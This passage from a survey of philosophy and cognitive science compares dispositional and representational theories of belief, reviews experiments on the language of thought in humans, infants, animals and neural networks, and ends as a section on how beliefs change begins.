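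Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a fuller theory of personality might trace traits to mental structures that cause behaviour, much as they trace beliefs to representations. Comparing beliefs to traits therefore persuades only those who already think traits are superficial.

### When behaviour and architecture come apart

Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that has all the dispositions of someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, but whose internal workings otherwise differ from ours as much as possible. While snooping on our internet, it sees an advertisement for a pair, recoils, and exclaims something in its own language that combines a word it regularly uses for plaid dungarees with a word it regularly uses for things that revolt it. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it would think less of anyone who chose to wear them. It also has matching feelings and draws matching conclusions.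 Schwitzgebel suggests that most of us would find it natural to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

He also imagines the reverse, a being built as much like us as possible but with none of these dispositions, and thinks we would deny that it has the belief. In a more detailed example of this kind from Schwitzgebel, a brain scanner finds in Andi's belief box a sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. But if asked, Andi would guess three feet. If she saw a picture of a giraffe as tall as a man, she would assume that it wasn't a newborn, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the truth. Nobody is threatening her or tampering with her brain.

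Andi's case is a weak objection to Fodor and to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. On their accounts, a mental sentence is a belief only if it plays the causal role of belief. Andi's sentence has no effect on what she says, expects or infers, so they can agree that she lacks the belief. Schwitzgebel anticipates this kind of reply. He would look for the greatest divergence between structure and dispositions that a given deep theory allows, and he bets that even in that case it would be better to classify by dispositions.

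The alien is a harder case for them, because it has the dispositions without the architecture. They could reply that nothing could have all those dispositions without structured representations. If the alien can combine its view of dungarees with anything else it believes, the argument from systematicity suggests that its thoughts have reusable parts, which would make it more like us than the story implies. Schwitzgebel needs his case only to be conceptually possible, so he could switch to a being made of solid balsa wood. But people's reactions to a physically impossible being mainly show how they use the word "belief", and a psychofunctionalist can doubt that those reactions show what beliefs are.

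Schwitzgebel claims that we ascribe a belief when the relevant dispositions are robustly present, deny it when they are robustly absent, and hesitate or disagree when they are mixed. Someone might call dungarees hideous and avoid wearing them, but feel secret delight on seeing them, or experience only the sound of a trumpet. Schwitzgebel thinks we would then be reluctant to say that this person believes dungarees are hideous. If the feelings are present but the behaviour is missing, our judgment depends on why it is missing. Paralysis would excuse the missing behaviour, but it is hard to know what to say about someone who feels passionately sure that P and, for no reason, has no inclination to assert it or act on it.

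He supports most of this with his own sense of what people would say, and reports no survey of cases like the alien. Even if people do judge cases the way he says, representationalists would expect much the same judgments. On their view, dispositions are the usual effects of stored beliefs and our main evidence for them, so we ascribe beliefs when we see the effects. Doctors identified infections by their symptoms long before anyone knew about bacteria, but an infection isn't the same thing as its symptoms. Only cases that stipulate an unfamiliar architecture can separate the two views, and those are the cases we have had the least practice judging.

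### Schmelief

Schwitzgebel's second argument depends less on intuition. He says we want to know what people believe because we care about what they would do, feel and infer. If you are buying a friend a birthday present, her opinion of plaid dungarees matters because it affects whether she would like a pair. Her cognitive architecture matters only because it supports such reactions.

Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan acts, feels and reasons about them in the same way but has a different deep architecture. A deep theorist may have to say that Jordan doesn't believe they are hideous, so we invent the word "schmelieve" for Jordan's state. We would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel offers "lululieve". This third word would be the most useful, because we could apply it to new acquaintances without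 knowing anything about their architecture, and it would describe what we wanted to know about them. Schwitzgebel concludes that lululieving is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believing" all along.

The argument makes a good case that people need a superficial concept of belief in everyday life. It doesn't follow that psychologists need the same one. Jewellers call two different minerals "jade" because their customers rarely care about the difference, but a mineralogist has to distinguish them. Likewise, a psychologist who wants to explain why Trina reasons as she does may need a concept that applies to her but not to Jordan.

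The idea that this is a choice about words would not trouble Schwitzgebel. He thinks there are only better and worse ways of conceptualizing the world, given our values and the empirical facts. He chooses the broader concept even in theoretical work because a theory based on details of human architecture would exclude aliens and machines too hastily. This worry is close to Block's charge of chauvinism.

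The example also assumes that Trina and Jordan always respond alike. If their architectures are very different, they will probably respond differently to something, such as fatigue, flattery or a long argument, which would mean their dispositions differ too. Schwitzgebel can still say they share a belief if ordinary people wouldn't regard the differing dispositions as characteristic of it. For a psychofunctionalist, though, those may be the dispositions that reveal what belief is.

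### People who half believe

Schwitzgebel developed his account partly to deal with "in-between" cases, in which it seems wrong to say that a person has a belief and also wrong to say that she lacks it. His examples include these:

- Over a lifetime, someone gradually loses the ability to recall and recognize another person's name.
- A mother asserts that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she would tell her therapist that she is worried.
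- Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives toward the bridge, remembers the email when he sees it, and makes the same mistake the following day.
- Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her, and a good comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from anyone else. This affects her grading.

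Schwitzgebel thinks that "believes" is vague, and that Ben and Juliet are borderline cases. He compares them to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Whether we can call it stable depends on whether we want to play games on it or print a dissertation. To describe it carefully, we would drop the words "stable" and "unstable" and say when it crashes. In the same way, once we have described how Juliet acts, feels and reasons in different circumstances, there is nothing left to discover about what she believes.

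Other philosophers have wanted a more definite answer. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet believes only what she professes, and Gendler calls her automatic reactions "aliefs". Schwitzgebel objects that habits often respond to evidence, while considered opinions often don't. For example, someone who starts parking in a new place soon walks toward it without thinking. David Hunter would say that Juliet believes what her behaviour suggests, even though she rejects it. His view leaves out everything she would conclude on reflection. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that such beliefs shift with the context, but this leaves it unclear what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else.

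The remaining option is that Juliet has both beliefs. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes one version of this idea, in which an unconscious biased belief guides unreflective behaviour and a conscious unbiased belief guides planned action. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that Juliet has contradictory beliefs, and they explain this by fragmentation, with each belief kept in a separate fragment. In a simpler example from David Lewis, he once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could keep all three beliefs because he didn't use them together. On this account, Juliet's conscious planning and speech draw on the egalitarian fragment, and her low-level behaviour draws on the racist one.

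Lewis and Stalnaker accepted fragmentation without accepting that beliefs are representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that without stored beliefs, it is unclear what the fragments are fragments of. On their view, contradictory beliefs persist because the mind keeps them in different places and retrieves them at different times.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead explain the cases of Ben and the forgotten name by distinguishing a failure of storage from a failure of access. Ben has the information about the bridge but doesn't retrieve it at the right moment. Someone who can't recall a name but recognizes it on a list still has the name in memory. Access comes in degrees, because a representation can be available to more or fewer mental systems, with more or less effort, and under more or fewer conditions. They argue that the cases seem to have no clear answer because the descriptions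 leave out these details, which psychologists could test.

This works well for Ben because it explains why seeing the bridge brings back the email, whereas a description of his dispositions records only that it does. The forgotten name is more difficult. If storage is enough for belief, someone who could never again retrieve the name would still believe that it was her old neighbour's, as long as a trace remained. If belief also requires some degree of access, it will have borderline cases after all. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call stored representations "literally believed", which suggests that storage is enough.

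Fragmentation fits Juliet less neatly than it fits Lewis. Her bias affects her deliberate decisions about hiring and grading as well as her low-level behaviour, and she sometimes has explicitly racist thoughts that she quickly rejects. A theorist could add fragments to match whatever she does, so the explanation needs independent evidence about which fragments she has and when she uses them. Schwitzgebel also points out that a representation in one subsystem isn't automatically a belief. The early visual system, for example, contains representations that nobody believes. The main representationalist theories require a belief to be integrated to some degree with the rest of the mind, and neither of Juliet's attitudes is fully integrated. He therefore thinks that representationalists, too, should regard her as an in-between case.

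That argument also limits what the cases can prove. In 2010 Schwitzgebel acknowledged that representationalists can allow for partial belief, and that the picture of belief as all-or-nothing comes from metaphors such as the belief box. More recently Schwitzgebel has listed gradual change and in-between belief among the main problems for representationalism. They are problems for a version in which a representation is almost always definitely present or definitely absent, and its presence settles whether someone has the belief.

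### Too many beliefs

Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, presumably fewer than ten, and perhaps fewer than 127. The list has no end, so she can't have a separate mental sentence for every item.

Fodor's restriction to core cases was meant to deal with this, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's prediction about response times offers a way to test it. If someone has stored only the sentence that there are eight planets, she should accept "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". But remembering an old password may take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, even if the question about atoms is new. The prediction therefore concerns relative speed when other things are equal, and a slow answer doesn't by itself show that someone made an inference.

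Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, doubts that the distinction between stored and inferred beliefs can be so important. Suppose Cynthia knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager, a cheap beer, in her refrigerator door. We can describe this fact in terms of the beer's brand, price, number, location, container and so on. Nine variables with ten possible values each yield a billion closely related propositions, and Cynthia plausibly believes them all. Storing only one per cent of them would still take ten million representations. So almost all her beliefs about the beer must be tacit, and the supposedly normal case, in which a believer has a representation of exactly what she believes, is rare.

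A representationalist could say that Cynthia believes whatever she can quickly derive from what she has stored, but this gives her too many beliefs. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by three only if its digits add up to a multiple of three can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by three. Yet most people don't seem to believe this until they have done the sum. Also, in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if Cynthia has stored one, she might tacitly believe every proposition.

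The problem about contradictions looks especially awkward for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think that people often have contradictory beliefs. They can reply that the mind may never combine contradictory sentences from different fragments in an inference, and that it need not follow every rule in a logic textbook anyway. They can also avoid the problem about 112, because they say that a proposition someone could infer but hasn't stored is not literally a belief. But this implies that Cynthia may not literally believe that there are fewer than 127 bottles in her fridge, though she would say so at once and be astonished to find more.

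Schwitzgebel is also sceptical about measuring response times, because the sentences differ in length and difficulty and it would be hard to separate the time needed for inference from the time needed to understand the words. An experiment could reduce this problem by telling one group that there is beer in the fridge and another that there is Lucky Lager in it, then testing both groups on the same sentences. If each group were faster on the sentence that matched what it had heard, the difficulty of the sentences couldn't explain the difference, though familiarity with the wording still might. The prediction is therefore testable, but a clear result would be easier to get for newly learned facts than for long-held beliefs.

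Schwitzgebel's own solution is that stereotypes overlap. If a chart shows only seven planets, someone who believes that there are eight will look for the missing one, and so will someone who believes that the number of planets is one less than nine. A person who fits one stereotype therefore comes close to fitting the other. As descriptions of her belief get further from anything she would naturally say, they go from apt to awkward to silly, and there is no exact point at which she stops having the belief described.

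This treats the planets example more naturally than a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs does. But Schwitzgebel still has to explain why most people don't yet believe that 112 isn't divisible by three. He says they are only disposed to believe it, and he allows that the boundary between believing something and being disposed to believe it is fuzzy. The obvious difference is that they would have to work it out before believing it. That is close to the distinction between stored and inferred beliefs, but it doesn't require every proposition to fall clearly on one side.

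### How much ordinary usage counts

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that any empirically respectable version of their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". People acquire, store and retrieve representations unconsciously, and the effects on behaviour can be surprising, so we should expect simple answers about what someone believes to be wrong in many cases. They prefer to let the science of belief decide such cases.

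This is a reasonable response to most of Schwitzgebel's cases, since nobody expects a theory of memory to agree with everything people say about remembering. But the concession weakens some of their arguments. The argument from opacity relies on the judgment that an astronomer can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is, and the argument from shared content relies on ordinary reports of hopes, doubts and beliefs. If they set aside what people say about Cynthia's fridge, they need a reason to trust what people say about the astronomer. The best reason would be that some everyday judgments match distinctions that experiments confirm, but then the experiments would matter more than either set of intuitions.

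### Interpretivism and anti-realism

Dennett and Davidson are known as interpretivists because they define belief by how someone could interpret a being's behaviour. For interpretivists, the main issue is what ascribing beliefs does for us.

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, develops this view through an analogy with colour. Objects that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and a single object can look different to different people. In the 2010s a photograph of a striped dress became famous because about 60 per cent of people saw the dress as white and gold and about 30 per cent as blue and black. Curry argues that colour is therefore partly a matter of how an object relates to those who see it, just as being nutritious is relative to the eater, since wood is nutritious for termites but not for us.

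People with different brain states can have the same belief. And if lakes on another planet contained a different liquid that looked just like water, someone there could be in the same brain state as a person on Earth but have a belief about that liquid rather than water. Curry concludes that we should distinguish "attitudes of belief", which people ascribe to each other in everyday life, from "cognitive states of belief", which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind. The attitudes consist of dispositions that make someone count as a believer to those who ascribe beliefs.

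If Curry is right, Schwitzgebel may be describing one thing and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum another, and both accounts could be largely correct. Curry also holds that there would be no believers without creatures that ascribe beliefs. This is hard to accept if it means that an animal hiding from a predator had no beliefs until some other animal evolved to interpret it. Curry can reply that the animal might already have had cognitive states of belief. But then those states would explain why it hid, and explaining behaviour is one of the main reasons people talk about beliefs.

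The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko calls himself an anti-realist about belief. As Schwitzgebel presents his view, Posłajko thinks the everyday concept of belief is deep, because ordinary people take beliefs to be stored internal states that cause what we do. If there are no such states, or if they don't form a natural kind, our concept is misleading and needs revision. Beliefs would still exist, and it would still be true and useful to say that someone believes something, but people would have been wrong about what sort of thing a belief is.

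Posłajko therefore agrees with Fodor about what people mean by "belief", but thinks they can keep ascribing beliefs even if Fodor is wrong about the mind. Schwitzgebel suspects that the everyday concept has both deep and superficial elements, which theorists can make precise in different ways. This disagreement is partly empirical, because if Posłajko is right about the concept, people who hear that the alien has no stored internal states should become less willing to say that it believes anything about dungarees.

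Posłajko and Schwitzgebel agree that the concept of belief can change. Posłajko holds that no fact about what belief really is prevents us from using the word in whatever way is convenient. Schwitzgebel describes a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it left a client's pills, although someone has moved them. It would be natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer. Schwitzgebel's own account requires consciousness for full belief, so strictly he would say only that the robot has a belief*. He expects people to drop the asterisk and eventually to regard this broader use of the word as literal.

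## Experiments on the format of human and animal thought

Even if everyday judgments can't settle what belief is, experiments might show how minds store and combine information. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue that a language of thought explains many findings about vision, infants, animals and fast, unreflective reasoning. They chose these areas for seeming the least like language. If sentence-like representations turn up even there, we should expect them in much of the rest of the mind. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 30 commentaries and a reply from the authors.

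Their claim is about format, the way a representation carries its information. A photograph, a floor plan and a sentence can all convey that the piano is next to the window, but in different formats. The authors claim that many mental representations, in many different systems, are sentence-like, but they accept that minds also use mental images, maps and associations.

### Six properties

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that make a format more like a language:

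- Discrete constituents are parts that can come and go separately. We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- Role-filler independence means that a part and its role each stay the same in any combination. JOHN is the same symbol in JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN, and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it.
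- Predicate–argument structure applies a predicate, such as IS TALL, to an argument, such as MARY, to form something true or false. The representation itself must have this structure. A single unit in a network could mean that John smokes without having any parts.
- Logical operators are symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF. They allow a mind to go from A OR B and NOT A to B, whatever A and B are about.
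- Inferential promiscuity is a readiness to combine with any other relevant representation in inference. For example, the thought that the shop closes at five can combine with thoughts about trains, hunger or a friend's habits. The authors require this to happen automatically, without help from a language such as English.
- Abstract content leaves out sensory detail. BOTTLE can stand for bottles in general, whereas a picture of a bottle has to give it some particular shape.

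Discrete constituents don't guarantee role-filler independence. For example, the simple network had separate units for TIGER, SEES and MOUSE but no way to represent their roles.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't treat any single property as the test of a language of thought. They think that many of the properties, and perhaps all, are unnecessary, and that different species or different systems in one mind could have languages of thought with only some of them. They mainly predict that the properties cluster, so that finding some of them in a system makes the others more likely. Like Fodor, they don't require every such system to be fully systematic or productive, but systematicity and productivity were central to his case, whereas they mostly rely on other evidence.

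The prediction is less risky than it sounds, because the properties overlap. As the authors define it, predicate–argument structure requires discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so finding all three together is no surprise. Finding logical operators in a system with abstract content would be more informative, since neither property requires the other. In another commentary, McGrath, Russin, Pavlick and Feiman ask whether the properties define a language of thought or are symptoms of some deeper mechanism. The authors reply that they don't know, though they lean toward symptoms.

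### Sorting cards and learning new concepts

A card-sorting experiment shows that people's behaviour can depend on how they represent a task. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum credit it to 1956 research by Jerome Bruner and colleagues. Some people are told to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both instructions pick out the same 26 cards, but people given the first are much faster and make fewer mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give no times or error rates.

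In their explanation, someone given the negative instruction still sees a spade as a spade, then has to convert SPADE into NON-DIAMOND AND NON-HEART to match it to her belief about what to do. They think a dispositionalist would expect both groups to have the same disposition to put the black cards in the pile. A dispositionalist could answer that one group is disposed to do it quickly and the other slowly, but this leaves the difference in speed unexplained.

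The experiment gives good evidence that people represent the task in different ways. It is weaker evidence about the format of belief, because the participants have just heard an instruction in natural language and may be repeating it to themselves. A sorter who realizes that "non-diamonds and non-hearts" means "black cards" would presumably sort faster, and both sides could explain that too.

In 2016, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman tried to find out which logical symbols people use. They taught participants invented concepts through examples. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. They then compared participants' answers with those of computer models that had different built-in symbols.

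Models of this kind choose between hypotheses by Bayes's rule:

*P(hypothesis | examples) ∝ P(examples | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)*

The first term on the right measures how well a hypothesis fits the examples. The second is its probability before any examples, which is higher for simpler hypotheses. Simplicity depends on the model's vocabulary. A model with OR can express "blue or green" as BLUE OR GREEN. A model whose only operator is NAND, which means "not both", needs (BLUE NAND BLUE) NAND (GREEN NAND GREEN), because BLUE NAND BLUE amounts to NOT BLUE. The second model will therefore need more evidence before it assigns this concept a high probability. If people learn the concept easily, that is evidence for a vocabulary that includes OR.

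Models with no logical operators, which represented only simple features or similarity to earlier examples, matched people poorly. Models with a single operator did better, and models with AND, OR, NOT, IF and IF AND ONLY IF did better still. Adding quantifiers such as "every" and "some" improved the match further, but adding more powerful quantifiers, which range over properties, did not.

Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, doubts that such results reveal the basic symbols of thought. The participants were adults, and the shapes and colours were easy to put into words. Even on simple rules, performance depends on how easily people can name the things involved. People also have great difficulty with exclusive "or", as in "blue or square, but not both". Unless some operators are harder to use than others, this difficulty is hard to reconcile with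 the models that did well, because a vocabulary with NOT and IF AND ONLY IF can express exclusive "or" quite briefly. Lupyan adds that Piantadosi himself later argued that AND and OR need not be innate and that people could learn them.

Adults can have a language of thought even if people learn logical operators. The response to the commentaries drops Fodor's claim that all basic concepts are unlearned, so this part of the objection is stronger against Fodor than against his successors. The point about naming is more serious, because participants may have been using English rather than a mental language.

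### Object files

Research on vision partly avoids that problem. An "object file" is a temporary representation that picks out an object, tracks it as it moves and stores some of its features. In one kind of experiment, a symbol appears briefly in each of two boxes, the boxes move, and a symbol then appears in one of them. People respond faster if the same symbol appeared in that box before.

The same benefit occurs if people first see a picture of an apple and then the word "apple", so the file seems to contain something more abstract than a picture. Seeing "bread" doesn't produce the benefit for "butter", which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the benefit comes from an association between ideas.

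Object files also lose their contents piece by piece. People can forget whether a book was open but remember its colour, and they sometimes remember one object's feature as belonging to another. Some of these effects persist when people have to repeat words aloud, which makes it hard to name what they see. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this as evidence for discrete constituents and role-filler independence. They also distinguish features that help people track an object from features that the file only stores. If a ball passes behind a screen and comes out in the right place but in a different colour, people usually treat it as the same ball. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues compare this distinction to the grammatical difference between "that spherical object is red" and "that red object is spherical".

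Attah and Machery object that mixing up features is too weak a sign of role-filler independence. The authors reply that although a picture-like system could also combine features wrongly initially, the swaps they cite happen in memory, after the objects and their features are stored. They add that the results could have gone the other way, since earlier research suggested that people remember an object and its features as a single unit.

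A record with columns for colour, shape and location would explain much of this evidence. It would have roles (the columns) and fillers (the entries), but it could not represent that the ball is *not* red, or that it is red *or* blue. As far as the authors knew, nobody had studied whether object files contain logical operators, so the evidence from vision does not show that object files have a property that most clearly distinguishes sentences from other structured formats.

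Ned Block argues in another commentary that perception itself is picture-like and only visual working memory is sentence-like. The authors disagree, because they think both use the same object files, but they say they could accept his view and limit their claim to visual memory. Limiting the claim would do little to weaken the language-of-thought account of belief, since a belief has to persist after the perception ends.

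### Infants and other animals

Evidence from infants could show whether sentence-like thought comes before language. In a 1996 study by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, infants saw a duck come out from behind a screen and go back, and then a ball do the same. When the screen came down, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was only one object, which suggests that they expected two. Ten-month-olds didn't, perhaps because they lacked concepts such as DUCK and BALL or failed to use them.

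Maayan Stavans and Renée Baillargeon later found that even four-month-olds could succeed if they first saw what the objects were for, such as a marker drawing or a knife cutting. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that younger infants have the relevant concepts but need help to use them.

Xu's commentary sets a higher standard. To establish that infants have a concept of ducks, researchers need to show that infants expect two objects when they see a duck and a ball, but not when they see two different ducks. They also need to show that the infants can tell the two ducks apart. Otherwise, the infants may be relying on visible features alone. Xu thinks learning words may change infants' early representations into a language of thought, since infants hear many words for objects in their first year.

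The authors concede that the evidence about ordinary categories before 12 months isn't decisive. They cite an experiment in which 12-month-olds learned categories such as feathers and guitars without hearing names for them. The infants' brain activity then changed when an object switched category, but not when it changed into another object of the same category. This shows that infants can learn a category without learning its name. But these infants were already 12 months old and had heard plenty of other words, so the experiment doesn't rule out Xu's hypothesis.

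Research on logic in infants and animals has focused on "disjunctive syllogism", the inference from A OR B and NOT A to B. In the simplest test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one is empty. Two-year-olds and many animals choose the other cup. But Shanna Mody and Carey pointed out that the children and animals could succeed without OR. They might think only that the first cup may contain a reward and that the second may contain one, and then drop the first thought when they see that the first cup is empty.

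Mody and Carey used four cups in two pairs, with one reward in each pair. If one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair only might. Someone who only rules out the empty cup has no reason to prefer the cup that must contain a reward. Children of two and a half failed this test, but three-year-olds succeeded, and five-year-olds succeeded more often. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose a cup with a cashew in it on nearly every trial of a modified version, where chance was 33 per cent. Baboons were less successful.

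Carey thinks that baboons and young children may imagine only one possible location at a time. In a test with three cups, one reward is in a cup on its own and another is in one of a pair. If a child imagines that a particular cup in the pair holds the reward, that cup will look as good as the one on its own, so the child should choose the certain cup about half the time, as three-year-olds do. Another possible explanation is that the task overloads their memory. In a simpler version with transparent gumball machines, three-year-olds chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Chimpanzees also seem able to consider two possibilities at once. When they couldn't see which of two boxes held food, they usually pulled the ropes for both, but they pulled only one when the boxes were transparent.

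Griffin's result is the hardest for Carey's explanation to account for, though it comes from a single bird. The chimpanzees prepared for two possibilities, but they could have done so without OR by representing each possibility separately, as in the two-cup test.

Some researchers also interpret experiments on bees as evidence of abstract content that bees can use in practical inference. In one experiment, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to the centre of a platform by watching a dummy bee. When several balls were available, they used the closest one, even if it differed in colour and position from the one they had seen moved. In another, bumblebees recognized by sight objects that they had previously only touched in the dark. Honeybees trained to choose the smaller of two numbers went on to treat an empty display as smaller than any of those numbers. But bees could use a mental model of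 an object's shape for both touch and sight without that model being at all like a sentence, and none of these experiments tests for predicates or logical operators.

### Automatic inference

More direct evidence of logical structure comes from adults who aren't trying to reason. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a conditional such as "if there is a 3, then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for most of them to notice. Participants only had to say whether a further number was odd or even. They responded faster if that number was 8, as if they had already drawn the conclusion.

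A hidden 8 did not speed up responses to 3. This fits the conditional, which lets people infer 8 from 3 but not 3 from 8. An association between the two numbers might have worked in both directions, although associations can also be stronger in the order people meet the words. The experimenters found no similar effect for disjunctive syllogism, so the best evidence that adults apply a logical rule unconsciously concerns a different rule from the one tested in the cup experiments.

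Logical form also affects people's judgments when they are told to ignore it. The argument "all birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" is valid, but its conclusion is false. People reject "penguins fly" more slowly and less confidently when it follows from the premises than when it doesn't, even if their only task is to judge whether it is believable. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that this effect persists when people do another demanding task at the same time, which makes it unlikely that they are deliberately checking the argument.

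Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham's research bears more directly on belief. They told participants that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Participants who then saw the pentagon came to have a negative attitude to Ibbonif, whereas if people merely associate ideas, "trustworthy" and "malicious" should have cancelled out. The effect appeared both in what participants said and in the implicit association test, which uses response times to measure attitudes that people may not report. Participants who saw the conditionals but no shape formed no such attitude.

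Participants who were told that a green circle meant that Ibbonif was malicious, and were then shown an orange square, had no basis for concluding anything about Ibbonif. But some participants drew a conclusion from this kind of evidence anyway when asked a separate question, and their implicit attitudes also changed as if the inference were valid.

These results are hard to explain by association alone, and they suggest that unreflective attitudes can depend on the logical structure of what people have learned. But the participants learned from sentences, so the experiments don't show that people would have structured thoughts without a public language.

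### Mistakes in reasoning

Lupyan thinks that if logical operators were fundamental to thought, people would be better at logic. Children under about five have great trouble learning categories based on even the simplest logical rules. In one experiment, adults had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was being acted on, and about 40 per cent failed to discover this rule in the time allowed. The others applied it more readily to typical agents than to unusual ones, although role-filler independence suggests that they should apply it equally readily to any agent.

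The 40 per cent figure isn't strong evidence against mental roles, because most people can tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" without being able to state the rule. The difference between typical and unusual agents is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the role isn't entirely independent of what fills it.

Their response attributes many errors to how the mind stores and uses beliefs rather than to their format. It also doesn't assume that mental operators are exactly like those of formal logic. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If successful reasoning is evidence for a language of thought and mistakes are put down to memory or attention, it is unclear what would count as evidence against the theory. The best defence is to predict in advance when the mistakes should disappear, as the experiments with four-month-olds and gumball machines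 tried to do.

Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought*, explain messy behaviour in a way that is more sympathetic to the language-of-thought account. They think that a language of thought has to work with other systems, including neural networks that recognize things and models of the world that estimate what is likely. Someone who hears that Alice beat Bart at tug-of-war will probably infer that Alice is stronger and that they weren't playing in mid-air, though neither conclusion follows logically. If a sharp, sentence-like thought always affects behaviour through such systems, psychologists will rarely see its effects in isolation.

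The authors agree that a language of thought is only one part of a larger system. They reject the suggestion by Oved and colleagues that concepts are abstractions from the procedures we use to recognize things. Their counterexample is that if Alice wins on a day too foggy for anyone to recognize her, it is still true that Alice won.

### Comparisons with neural networks

In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues compared people with image-recognition neural networks. Participants had to find the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. The participants included French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults who had no formal education and no words for geometric shapes. All three groups found the task easier with regular shapes, such as squares, than with irregular ones. A model that represented each shape as a list of geometric properties, such as right angles and parallel sides,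 matched people better than the networks did.

The Himba participants' results make it unlikely that people need schooling or geometrical vocabulary to represent shapes this way. But Sablé-Meyer and colleagues also tested baboons, which showed no advantage for regular shapes even after long training, and a neural network matched their behaviour better than a model with a sentence-like format did. At least in this task, a sentence-like format explains how people perform but not how baboons do.

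The comparison applies only to the networks that the researchers tested. Declan Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger networks, trained on far more data, responded to geometric shapes more like humans do, including in their sensitivity to regularity. The same caution applies to other failures that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe. Three image classifiers mistook circles with jagged edges for squares because they relied on small stretches of the outline rather than the whole shape. The image generator DALL-E 2 often failed to distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon". Those systems date from 2022 or earlier, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say they aren't claiming any limit on what neural networks can do. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn before them, they allow that a network could implement a language of thought.

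Mason Westfall discusses artificial agents that explore simulated rooms. The agents learn faster when they use categories taken from language to decide what counts as new. Westfall regards this as indirect support for a language of thought. The support is very indirect, because the categories came from systems that had learned from human descriptions. The agents may have benefited simply because people's words mark distinctions that are useful for acting.

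Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy raise a problem for all such comparisons. Neural networks can learn to prefer the same hypotheses as a Bayesian model without containing any of its symbols. So even if a symbolic model perfectly predicts which concepts people find easy, people may not have its symbols in their heads. The authors agree, and say they rely mainly on other kinds of experiment, giving more weight to timing. People take longer to memorize and recognize a shape when its description in a symbolic model is longer, which suggests their minds are processing something of similar complexity.

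In another commentary, David Chalmers points out that a system could have sentence-like representations even if its basic computing units don't individually stand for anything. A pattern across many units might represent that John loves Mary, and the system could use the pattern for many things besides logical inference. The authors accept this possibility but say the system would still be computing with mental sentences whenever it combined such patterns or drew inferences from them.

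They are less sure what to say about a network that had all six properties but worked quite differently from a brain. If a language of thought is just the cluster of properties, the network would have one. If some underlying mechanism produces the cluster in animals, a network without that mechanism would only resemble a system with a language of thought. They think this is an open empirical question, and the answer affects what finding these properties in a language model would prove.

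### From format to belief

A sentence-like format isn't enough for belief, since a hope can have the same format. Most of the experiments concern states that few people would call beliefs, such as a half-second memory of a coloured shape. The experiments with card sorters and with people who learned about Ibbonif come closest to testing belief, because what the participants took to be true affected what they did or felt. To find out what makes a representation a belief, psychologists also have to study how it changes, as they do in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict.

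If every human belief turned out to be sentence-like, that would be a discovery about human beliefs, but it would take a further argument to show that nothing else could be a belief. Psychofunctionalism could supply one if the laws that define belief applied only to sentence-like states. But the six properties come in degrees, and "The Best Game in Town" doesn't specify how many of them a belief must have. Schwitzgebel's alien could lack them all and still recoil from plaid dungarees. Schwitzgebel could accept all the results about cards, parrots and pentagons as discoveries about how some animals come to have the dispositions that, on his view, make them believers.

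## Experiments on how beliefs change, in people and in language models

A belief and a hope can have the same format, so a defender of the language-of-thought account needs something else to set belief apart. Psychofunctionalists look for it in the laws by which beliefs form and change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take their laws from social psychology, and propose roughly the following:

- People automatically believe a claim when they encounter it, before they have judged whether it is true.
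- Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, and people relieve the discomfort by whatever change of mind comes most easily.
- People seek out information that agrees with what they believe and avoid information that reflects badly on it.
- Contrary evidence can make a very strong belief even stronger.
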